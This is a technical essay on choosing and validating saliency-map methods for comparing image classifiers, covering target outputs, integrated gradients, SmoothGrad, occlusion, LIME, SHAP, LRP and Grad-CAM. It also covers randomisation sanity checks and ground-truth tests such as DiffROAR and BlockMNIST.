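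Srinivas and Fleuret go further and advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients altogether. They point out that one can read $e^{S_c}$ as an unnormalised probability density over images of class $c$. The logit gradient then shows what would make the image more typical of the class, which is not the same as what distinguishes the class from others. To test this reading, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with penalties that brought this implicit density closer to that of real images or moved it further away. The maps became better at identifying unimportant pixels in the first case and worse in the second. But their objection is weaker for a difference between two logits. On their reading, this difference is the log ratio of the two class densities (up to a constant), so whatever makes an image equally typical of both classes cancels.

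The class an output is compared with affects which features a saliency map highlights. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on a network that classifies bird species, using images on which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the top two species differed mostly in intensity, while the weighted-contrast maps were almost complementary. When the researchers blurred everything outside the positive area of the second species' map, that species' share of the top two's combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the weighted-contrast map. The ordinary maps seem mainly to show where the bird is, and the weighted-contrast maps to show which features distinguish it from a similar bird.

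The strongest rival class is an awkward reference for comparing networks because it can differ between them. If the runner-up is a fulmar in one network and a gull in another, their maps are based on different contrasts. The weights in the weighted contrast also depend on the network. Naming the rival class in advance or using the centred logit is safer.

Default settings can lead users to explain a logit or a probability without noticing that they had a choice. Wang and Wang observe that image classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used library, usually end at the logits, so popular explanation tools often explain a logit even with methods designed for probabilities. Published advice on which to use conflicts. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for Grad-CAM, because fading is a problem there, and probabilities for integrated gradients. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity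 Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients better with logits. A logit difference avoids both the fading and the arbitrary shift, so it makes most of this dispute unnecessary.

### Testing whether the map changes with the class

If the maps for "terrier" and "poodle" highlight the same pixels, neither explains why the network predicted one class rather than the other. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested attribution methods for this problem. For each correctly classified image, it compared the maps for the most likely and second most likely classes by measuring the overlap between their top 5% of pixels. A method passed on a given network if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

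They tested five methods from the Grad-CAM family, along with their own method, CASE. The results for ImageNet were:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
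| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Every method passed on DenseNet, which Williamson and colleagues at first seem to credit to the architecture. When they took the maps from a slightly later layer, the normalisation layer just before the classifier's final stage, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. They attribute the difference to sparse activity in the original layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. But in the standard DenseNet-201 that layer has only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so the good result may apply to only a small part of the network. Someone who compares DenseNet with ResNet using Grad-CAM could easily mistake a difference between layers for a difference between learned features.

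The test is easy to pass, since two unrelated random maps would share about 5% of their top pixels. A method can also fail without being wrong, because the top two classes are often similar animals and the network may use the animal's head as evidence for both. The test covers only convolutional networks and the Grad-CAM family, so it does not show how input gradients would perform.

CASE has an advantage because its design comes close to optimising for low overlap. It takes the target's gradient at the hidden layer and removes the component that points in the average direction of the three classes most often confused with the target. Blacking out its top pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much as for the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet, but less than for LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG. A CASE map can still change when the same function is added to every logit, because removing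 a component is not the same as subtracting a logit.

### What integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average

The plain gradient has no settings beyond the target. Other methods address its weaknesses, especially saturation and noise, but each needs further decisions. The formula for integrated gradients, with baseline $x'$ and image $x$, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

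Sundararajan and colleagues report that in practice a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations replaces the integral. The attribution scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline $x'$ for which $F(x')$ is near zero, such as a black image.

The result can depend heavily on that choice. Take the earlier example of the bird's head and wing, $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$, at the image $(1, 3)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, the path runs through the points $(t, 3t)$. The wing is brighter all the way, so the gradient is always $(0, 1)$ and the scores are $(0, 3)$. From the baseline $(4, 0)$, the path is $(4 - 3t,\ 3t)$, and the head is brighter until $t = 2/3$. The scores are then

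$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 4)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = -2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (3 - 0)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 1$$

Both results satisfy completeness: $0 + 3 = 3 - 0$ and $-2 + 1 = 3 - 4$. The first compares the bird with darkness, while the second compares it with a bird that has a very bright head, and fading the head lowers the output. Neither is wrong, but a reader who sees only the heatmap can't tell which comparison was used.

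The choice of baseline can also determine whether two networks get the same integrated-gradients scores. At $(3, 1)$, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and a network that computes just $x_1$ have the same gradient, and with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ both get scores of $(3, 0)$. With a baseline of $(0, 2)$, the first gets $(1.5, -0.5)$ and the second still gets $(3, 0)$. The path now starts where the wing is the brighter input, so it crosses the boundary where the maximum switches from $x_2$ to $x_1$, which can't be detected from the gradient at $(3, 1)$.

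The typical failure of integrated gradients comes from its first factor, the difference between the input and the baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline scores zero, so a black beak gets no credit from a black baseline, however much the network depends on it. The straight path from baseline to input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also satisfy completeness and implementation invariance, although Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that path methods need a gradient that exists along the path, which ReLU and max functions do not guarantee. For example, the two inputs of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ are tied all along the straight path from $(0,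 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so the scores depend on how the software handles ties.

SmoothGrad addresses noise by averaging the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The user chooses $n$ and the noise level $\sigma$. A common range for $\sigma$ is 10% to 20% of the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), also applies the procedure to other gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients.

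Averaging over noisy copies can mix in gradients from neighbouring linear regions. At $(3, 2.9)$, the plain gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is $(1, 0)$, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives about $(0.56, 0.44)$, because the noise makes the wing ($x_2$) the brighter input in 44% of copies. At $(3, 1)$ this almost never happens, and SmoothGrad matches the plain gradient of $(1, 0)$ to two decimal places. The map therefore describes a blurred version of the network, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of blur. Too much noise produces images unlike any in training. Even moderate noise can push pixels outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range copies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a version that keeps each copy within the range.

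### Methods that remove parts of the image

Occlusion replaces one region $R$ at a time with a filler, such as grey or a blur, and records the drop in the output:

$$O_R = F(x) - F(x_{\text{without } R})$$

Occlusion requires choosing the size and spacing of the covered regions and what to fill them with. Unlike a gradient, it measures the effect of a real, large change to the image. It typically fails by giving redundant evidence a score of zero, as in the earlier example of two equally bright spots. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the output may drop simply because the network was never trained on images with holes in them.

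LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes random combinations of regions. Let $z$ be a list with a 1 for each region that stays and a 0 for each that goes, and let $x_z$ be the resulting image. LIME then fits a linear model by solving

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_z \pi(z)\big(F(x_z) - b - w \cdot z\big)^2$$

usually with a penalty that keeps the model simple. The weights $w$ are the scores, and $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to images that resemble the original. The user must choose how to divide the image, the filler, the number of samples and the form of $\pi$. With too few samples, two runs on the same network and image can give different maps, which someone comparing networks could mistake for a difference between them. A linear model also cannot show that two regions matter only in combination.

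SHAP takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The score of region $i$ is its average contribution over all orders in which one could add the $d$ regions to the image:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all regions, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are present. With 196 square patches there are about $10^{59}$ possible sets, so software has to approximate the sum.

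The most consequential choice is what "present" means. Sarpong and Commey describe filling the absent regions from a fixed baseline, from randomly chosen images, or with content that fits the regions still present. The last option avoids unnatural images, but it can give credit to pixels that the network ignores. Suppose a network outputs the value of pixel $x_1$, and pixel $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in real images. Knowing $x_2$ then reveals $x_1$, so the two pixels share the credit equally. That may suit someone who studies the data, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the network uses.

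For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, the results are:

| Method | Baseline $(0, 0)$ | Baseline $(4, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $(0, 2)$ | $(-1, 2)$ |
| Integrated gradients | $(0, 3)$ | $(-2, 1)$ |
| SHAP with a fixed baseline | $(0.5, 2.5)$ | $(-2, 1)$ |

The plain gradient is $(0, 1)$ and needs no baseline. Here, changing the baseline alters the scores more than changing the method does.

Methods also often disagree outside toy examples. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction of a network that predicts diabetes from medical records. Body mass index counted towards the prediction under LIME and integrated gradients, but against it under SHAP. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the question of which method is correct usually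 has no answer, because each defines importance differently. This seems right for maps from sound methods with stated settings, but a map that depends on something irrelevant to the network's behaviour is still flawed.

### Methods that depend on how the network is built

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. In its basic form, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it to its inputs $x_i$ in proportion to what each contributed:

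$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

LRP also requires choosing a propagation rule, and users often apply different rules to different layers. For ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. Other rules can produce cleaner heatmaps, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP lacks implementation invariance.

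LRP can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ both equal $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Consider a common LRP rule that passes relevance only to inputs with a positive contribution. At $(1, 3)$, the ReLU in the first version outputs 0, so all the relevance goes to the direct term $x_2$ and the scores are $(0, 3)$. In the second version, the ReLU outputs 2, which the rule assigns to $x_2$, and the direct term $x_1$ adds 1, so the scores are $(1, 2)$. LRP is therefore a risky choice for comparing networks with different architectures.

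Grad-CAM also depends on the network's internal structure, as the DenseNet results show. Its maps are coarse. In DenseNet, each cell of the final 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard photograph, which is too large an area to separate a dog's eye from its ear. Using Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, also requires assuming that each patch's position in a late layer still matches its position in the image. Eriksson and colleagues note that the architecture does not guarantee this.

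### A shift in the pixel values

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed two networks that behave identically. The first classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. If a first-layer unit computes $w^T x + b$ and the input shifts by $m$, changing the bias to $b - w^T m$ keeps the unit's value the same. Both networks had the same weights, the same predictions and an accuracy of 98.3%.

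Plain gradients were also identical, but multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps. For example, with a single pixel, the first network might compute $2x$ and the second $2x + 2$. A pixel of 0.75 in the first encoding is −0.25 in the second, so both outputs are 1.5. The gradient is 2 in both, but gradient times input is 1.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. LRP also changed, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, but integrated gradients with a black baseline did not. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

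Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a chequered pattern. Integrated gradients now gave different maps for the two networks with every baseline they tried, and the pattern appeared in the heatmap. They conclude that such methods can mislead even when the model's predictions have not changed.

One can defend integrated gradients here because the two maps measure importance against different images. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. If the baseline shifts with the data, $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path are the same for both networks, and so are the maps. This also holds for the chequered pattern. The experiment therefore shows that a baseline has to be a particular picture, because the number zero stands for different pictures in different encodings.

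This problem could easily arise because published networks prepare their input differently. Some subtract the average colour of the training images, so a zero baseline is a brownish grey. Others scale the pixels to run from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey. Anyone comparing two such networks should choose the baseline in the original pixel values, before either network's preprocessing, and compute gradients with respect to those values too.

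### A recommended starting point

The difference between the logits of two classes chosen in advance is a sensible default target for comparing what two classifiers rely on. The centred logit is a good substitute when no particular rival class is of interest. Both targets depend only on the probabilities, and their attributions don't shrink just because a classifier is confident. They also give the rival classes the same weights in both networks. The log-odds weight the rival classes differently from network to network, so they are better suited to studying a single network.

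I would start with integrated gradients from at least two baselines, such as black and a blurred copy of the image, and add occlusion with the same patches and filler for both networks. Integrated gradients handles saturation and doesn't depend on how a network is built, but it can miss pixels that match the baseline. Using two baselines exposes some of those pixels. Occlusion provides a separate check because it makes large changes to the image, but it misses redundant evidence. A finding that holds for both methods is less likely to come from the settings of either. The plain gradient takes almost no extra compute and needs no baseline, but its noise, including its variation between retrained copies of a network, may be a reason to smooth it.

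Grad-CAM is adequate for roughly locating the evidence in an image, as long as the maps come from comparable layers. LIME and SHAP are more useful when an image divides naturally into a few parts, because there are then few enough combinations of parts to test. With any method, making a second map for the runner-up class is an easy way to check whether the first is specific to its class. It is best to fix the settings before looking at any maps, because with this many choices it is easy to keep adjusting them until a heatmap looks plausible.

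## Testing whether the map depends on what was trained

A heatmap that outlines a bird may not be evidence about the classifier, because an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines the bird too, without a network or any training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps of ImageNet photographs and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. The paper proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned, keep the photograph the same, and check whether the map changes.

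### Random weights

One test replaces the trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layer nearest the output, computes new maps, then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. Another version randomises each layer separately while leaving the others trained, and gave much the same results.

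Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between old and new maps in several ways, including the rank correlation of the pixel scores, once with their signs and once with absolute values. The methods fell into three groups:

- Plain gradient maps changed substantially, and Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as sensitive too.
- Guided backpropagation did not change at any stage, and neither did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. For a hand X-ray, guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.
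- Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute one stayed high, and the bird was still recognisable in the heatmap after several steps.

Grad-CAM passes less clearly than this grouping suggests. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed among the highest in structural similarity, along with those of guided backpropagation. A coarse, smooth map can probably keep its overall look while the ranking of its pixels changes.

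### Shuffled labels

A network with random weights can't classify anything, so it differs from a trained one in many ways at once. For the other, narrower test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of training images showing handwritten digits and clothing, then trained small networks until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had trained weights, but they had memorised their training images without learning how images relate to classes, and they did no better than chance on new images.

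Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed greatly from those of normally trained networks, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

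This result needs careful interpretation because only the digit varies between images, while the background is always black. A network that memorises shuffled labels also has to use the digit's pixels, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct both for it and for a network trained on the true labels. The two networks use the same location but have learned different patterns there, and a heatmap that doesn't distinguish positive from negative values can't show that difference.

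### How an untrained network outlines an object

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance to edge detection with a network that has a single convolutional layer and adds up the outputs of its ReLU units. A one-dimensional version is enough to show the mechanism. Take a row of six pixels and a filter with two random weights, −0.7 and 0.4, so that unit $i$ computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7\,x_i + 0.4\,x_{i+1})$$

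If the row is dark on the left and bright on the right, with pixel values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, each unit in the dark part receives −0.03 and each unit in the bright part receives −0.27, so all these units are off. Only the unit that spans the boundary receives a positive value, 0.29. The gradient is therefore $(0, 0, -0.7, 0.4, 0, 0)$, which is nonzero only at the edge, although the filter is untrained. In general, pixels in a uniform area share one activation pattern and so get the same gradient, while the pattern changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

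Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a simpler problem, because the input alone can make their maps similar. For example, an image might have 80% black pixels, with value 0, and 20% white pixels, with value 1. Multiplying it by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two products that are both zero at every black pixel. Their absolute scores therefore have a rank correlation of about 0.98, even though no trained network was involved. The signed rank correlation is about zero, because the white pixels are as likely to get opposite signs as equal ones. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the input, which helps explain its mixed result.

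The reference value for "no similarity" also matters. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing saliency maps with random noise, and got values within 0.005 of zero. But noise depends on neither the image nor the network. Two maps of the same photograph can score far above zero just because both depend on that photograph.

### The case against ranking methods by this test

Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomise the network's weights, because their maps change little. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that both methods were considerably better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients at identifying regions that mattered to the output. They tested this by blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image one after another. The paper gives several reasons why a good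 map might change little when the weights are randomised.

Part of the problem is that the usual similarity measure favours noise. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.1 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, the factor is then about 0.004. So a program that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which may be part of why they do so well.

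Partial randomisation also leaves much of the network intact. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the random upper part. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \nabla g \cdot \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_i}$$

If $\phi$ doesn't respond to pixel $i$, the right-hand side is zero for every $g$, trained or random. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, facial features and the outline of a fish kept their scores, while a lake surface and grass stayed unimportant throughout.

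Strongly active units tend to remain influential too. A unit in a random layer may receive input from two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other. If the more active group pushes the unit up, the less active group has only about a 3% chance of pushing it up at least as much, according to a theorem in the same paper. Bright regions of the last trained layer therefore usually dominate the map, whatever the random weights above them.

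In residual networks (ResNets), skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the network's 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP map barely changed, as it should if the network still computes much the same thing.

Binder and colleagues also cite criticism by others that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if signed maps are compared, and that some methods fail because of the task, not because their maps don't depend on the weights. They still accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations. They recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation has an effect, not for ranking the methods that pass.

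That advice seems right, but the objections are weaker when the goal is to infer learned features. The argument about $\phi$ doesn't apply once every layer is random, because no trained lower layers remain. A map can also be faithful to an untrained network that responds to edges. If the trained network produces the same map, the map may be faithful again, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

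### Full randomisation on three architectures

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which treats attribution as a game played backwards through the network, reports what remains of the maps at the end of the cascade. The test used 565 ImageNet images and three pretrained networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). The randomised copies had new weights in nearly all convolutional and linear layers, but the normalisation layers and the part of the transformer that computes its attention inputs kept their trained values.

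The table gives two measures of similarity between the original map and the map from the randomised copy. The first is the rank correlation of their absolute scores. The second is the correlation between their histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
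| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LRP-ε | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | constant map | 0.25 / 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

(LRP-ε is the basic LRP rule with a small constant that prevents division by values near zero. KernelSHAP approximates SHAP by sampling sets of regions.)

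The HOG correlations of about 0.86 for LIME and KernelSHAP come from the way these methods divide the image. Both used superpixels, irregular regions that software cuts out along the edges in the photograph. All pixels in a superpixel get the same score, so the boundaries in the map are the same for every network. The rank correlations were low, which shows that the scores inside the boundaries did change. For these methods, comparing one score per region is better than comparing the finished heatmaps.

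The constant maps on ResNet-50 arose because the randomised network's output no longer depended on the superpixels, so every region got the same score. The paper records the similarity as zero by convention, but this isn't a meaningful pass. A strongly negative correlation isn't one either, because it means the two maps still have structure in common. Grad-CAM++ had a rank correlation of −0.50 on ResNet-50, so the randomised network's map was partly a reversed copy of the original.

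*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output through the hidden units to the pixels, and measures the distance between the walks in two networks, which is 0 for identical walks and 1 for walks with no route in common. As the cascade went on, the distance rose to about the level that separates the trained network from a fully random one. Yet on ViT-B/16 the paper's own version of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.45 between the maps, the highest of any method tested, so the maps still resembled each other even though the calculation had changed almost completely. The paper acknowledges that such a map is still unsuitable for debugging a model, since a user sees only the picture.

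### Whether maps depend only weakly on the classifier

Akhtar and Jalwana make a more general argument to motivate their input-free pictures of classes. Their example is a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne, with very similar silhouettes. A classifier that recognises both uses quite different pieces of its piecewise function for the two images, but a saliency method may give nearly the same map for both. They say such a method depends only "weakly" on the classifier. They propose that it may explain a "canonical classifier", an idealised model that assigns the image its known label with near certainty, instead of the actual network.

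The example doesn't establish this, because it compares two images and the conclusion is about two classifiers. Suppose network A recognises both subjects by their outlines, while network B recognises both by their faces:

| | Panda | Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Map from network A | Outline | Outline |
| Map from network B | Face | Face |

Each network gives similar maps for the two images, so both rows fit the definition of weak dependence. But the maps differ completely between the networks, so a single column distinguishes A from B. Similar maps for two images are therefore not enough to show that different networks would produce the same map. Testing this requires holding the image fixed and changing the network, as the randomisation tests do.

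The argument also holds that a method starts from a known label and looks for the pixels that support it, so the ideal map marks the object whichever classifier is being explained. This is wrong for a classifier that recognises birds by the sky, because an accurate map would mark the sky. The argument works better as a warning against judging maps by how precisely they outline objects, since that standard rewards maps that would suit any good classifier. Akhtar and Jalwana observe that methods designed for precise maps fail sanity checks more often, which fits the results for guided backpropagation.

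*Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* (2022) also provides direct evidence that maps carry information about the network. The researchers computed saliency maps from several networks, labelled each map with its source network, and trained secondary networks to predict the label from the map. The secondary networks learned to identify the source for several attribution methods, and for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets. Some attribution methods shared fingerprints and others had unique ones.

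Two networks' maps can be nearly identical and still contain enough information to tell which network produced each one. Suppose every map is the sum of a part that depends only on the photograph and a fixed pattern specific to the network, with a tenth of the photograph part's standard deviation. Two networks' maps of the same photograph then have a correlation of $1/1.01 \approx 0.99$. But a 224 by 224 pixel map has 50,176 values, and a detector can add up the faint evidence from all of them. If the photograph part varies independently from pixel to pixel, matching the map against the right network's pattern gives a score about 22 standard deviations above chance.

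The fingerprint may have nothing to do with learned features. It could come from the architecture, such as a faint grid left by the spacing of the convolutions, or from the random initial weights. Borji (2022), in *Logits are predictive of network type*, ran a similar experiment with outputs instead of maps. A classifier could tell which network had produced a list of logits with accuracy well above chance, and it did better for randomly initialised networks than for pretrained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing, so the identifying information in their logits can't be about learned features. The training noise that Woerl and colleagues found in saliency maps would also help to identify a network. This noise is often larger than the signal and includes coarse differences that look like a change of explanation.

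A saliency map may follow the image closely and differ measurably between networks without showing what either network has learned. The difference is evidence of what they have learned only if it depends on training and recurs when training is repeated.

### Running the check on one's own networks

A full check needs three more networks with the same architecture as the original: an untrained copy, a copy trained on shuffled labels, and a copy trained normally from a new random seed. The tests by Adebayo and colleagues don't include the last one, but without it a map made of noise passes easily.

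1. Fix the attribution method, its settings, the target output and a few hundred images. Use the same class for all networks, because an untrained network's own top class is arbitrary.
2. Give every layer of the untrained copy new weights, including the normalisation layers. Check that its output still varies between images and that its maps aren't constant, then repeat with a few other seeds.
3. Train the shuffled-label copy until it fits more than 95% of its training labels, and confirm that it performs at chance on new images. If the dataset is too large for this, use a subset and train normal networks on the same subset for comparison.
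4. For each image, compute the rank correlation between the original network's map and the map from each copy, with and without signs. Use the raw scores, not the coloured heatmaps. For LIME and SHAP, use one score per region.

The comparison between the untrained copy and the normally retrained copy is the most informative. Suppose the original network's maps correlate at 0.60 on average with those of the retrained copy. If their correlation with the untrained copy's maps is 0.55, most of the agreement comes from the photographs or the architecture, and the maps are poor evidence of learned features. If it is 0.05, the maps depend on training in a way that recurs when the network is retrained. If both correlations are instead near zero, the maps are mostly specific to one training run, and their low similarity to the untrained copy's maps is weak evidence about learned features.

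The shuffled-label copy helps separate the effect of learning the classes from the effect of training in general. If its maps resemble the original's as closely as the retrained copy's do, the maps probably show where the image has content that any trained network would use. Photographs with detailed backgrounds are useful in this comparison because when the background is blank, the object is the only thing either network can use.

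Someone who has only a downloaded network can still run the weight test, because it requires no training. They can also use another published set of weights for the same architecture in place of the retrained copy. Randomising the layers one after another is optional. It can show which layers a map depends on, but similarity between the maps in the early steps is hard to interpret because most of the network is still trained.

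## Testing whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the network uses

A saliency map can pass the randomisation tests because it depends on training, yet still mark the wrong pixels. Detecting this error requires knowing which pixels the network uses, and nobody knows this for ordinary photographs. Hand-drawn outlines of objects are a poor substitute. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that they record where the object is, while the network's evidence may lie elsewhere, such as in the sky in the earlier bird example. Rawal and colleagues add that scoring maps against one fixed answer per image rewards methods that produce the same map for every network.

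Ground-truth tests avoid this problem by using images built so that only one known pattern predicts the label. The experimenter trains a network on these images, confirms that it uses the pattern, and then checks whether the map marks it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth, the features that determine the label in the data and those that influence the model's prediction. The confirmation matters because these can differ. If two patterns both predict the label, the network may learn only one of them, as in the four-block images of Teney and colleagues.

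### Removing pixels and retraining

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger input gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. They began with ordinary image datasets. For each image, they ranked the pixel values by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two new datasets, one that kept only the top $k$ percent of values in each image and one that kept only the bottom $k$ percent, with everything else set to zero. Finally, they trained new networks of the same architecture on each dataset and compared their accuracy on test images masked in the same way:

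$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A positive value supports the assumption, and a random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining is necessary because a network that has never seen mostly blank images may fail on them for that reason alone. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the measure builds on an earlier benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in which several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings.

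DiffROAR was positive at every $k$ below 100% for a small fully connected network trained on house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking was generally no better than a random one. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. At $k = 20\%$ on CIFAR-10, DiffROAR was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for three other architectures.

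These negative values cast doubt on gradient maps but don't prove them wrong. A retrained network may learn from pixels that the original ignored, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on both networks learning the same features. The positions of the remaining pixels could also reveal the label, because each map was specific to the predicted class. Replacing the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros did not change the results on CIFAR-10, but a network can still distinguish the noise from the rest of the photograph.

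### Scores that leak into an empty block

To remove this doubt, Shah and colleagues created a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains a square with lines through it, which carries no information about the label. A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. A map of the pixels these networks used should therefore leave the null block dark.

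The gradient maps highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this problem feature leakage, in which the map of one image also marks places where the signal appears in other images. When the digit was always on top, in both training and test images, the maps of newly trained networks marked the digit and left the null block dark. Leakage also occurred with other pairs of digits and with all ten. Maps from integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion showed it too, and some LRP maps of the ResNet marked only the null block. Leftover randomness from initialisation is an unlikely cause, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated and those after training were at least ten times as large.

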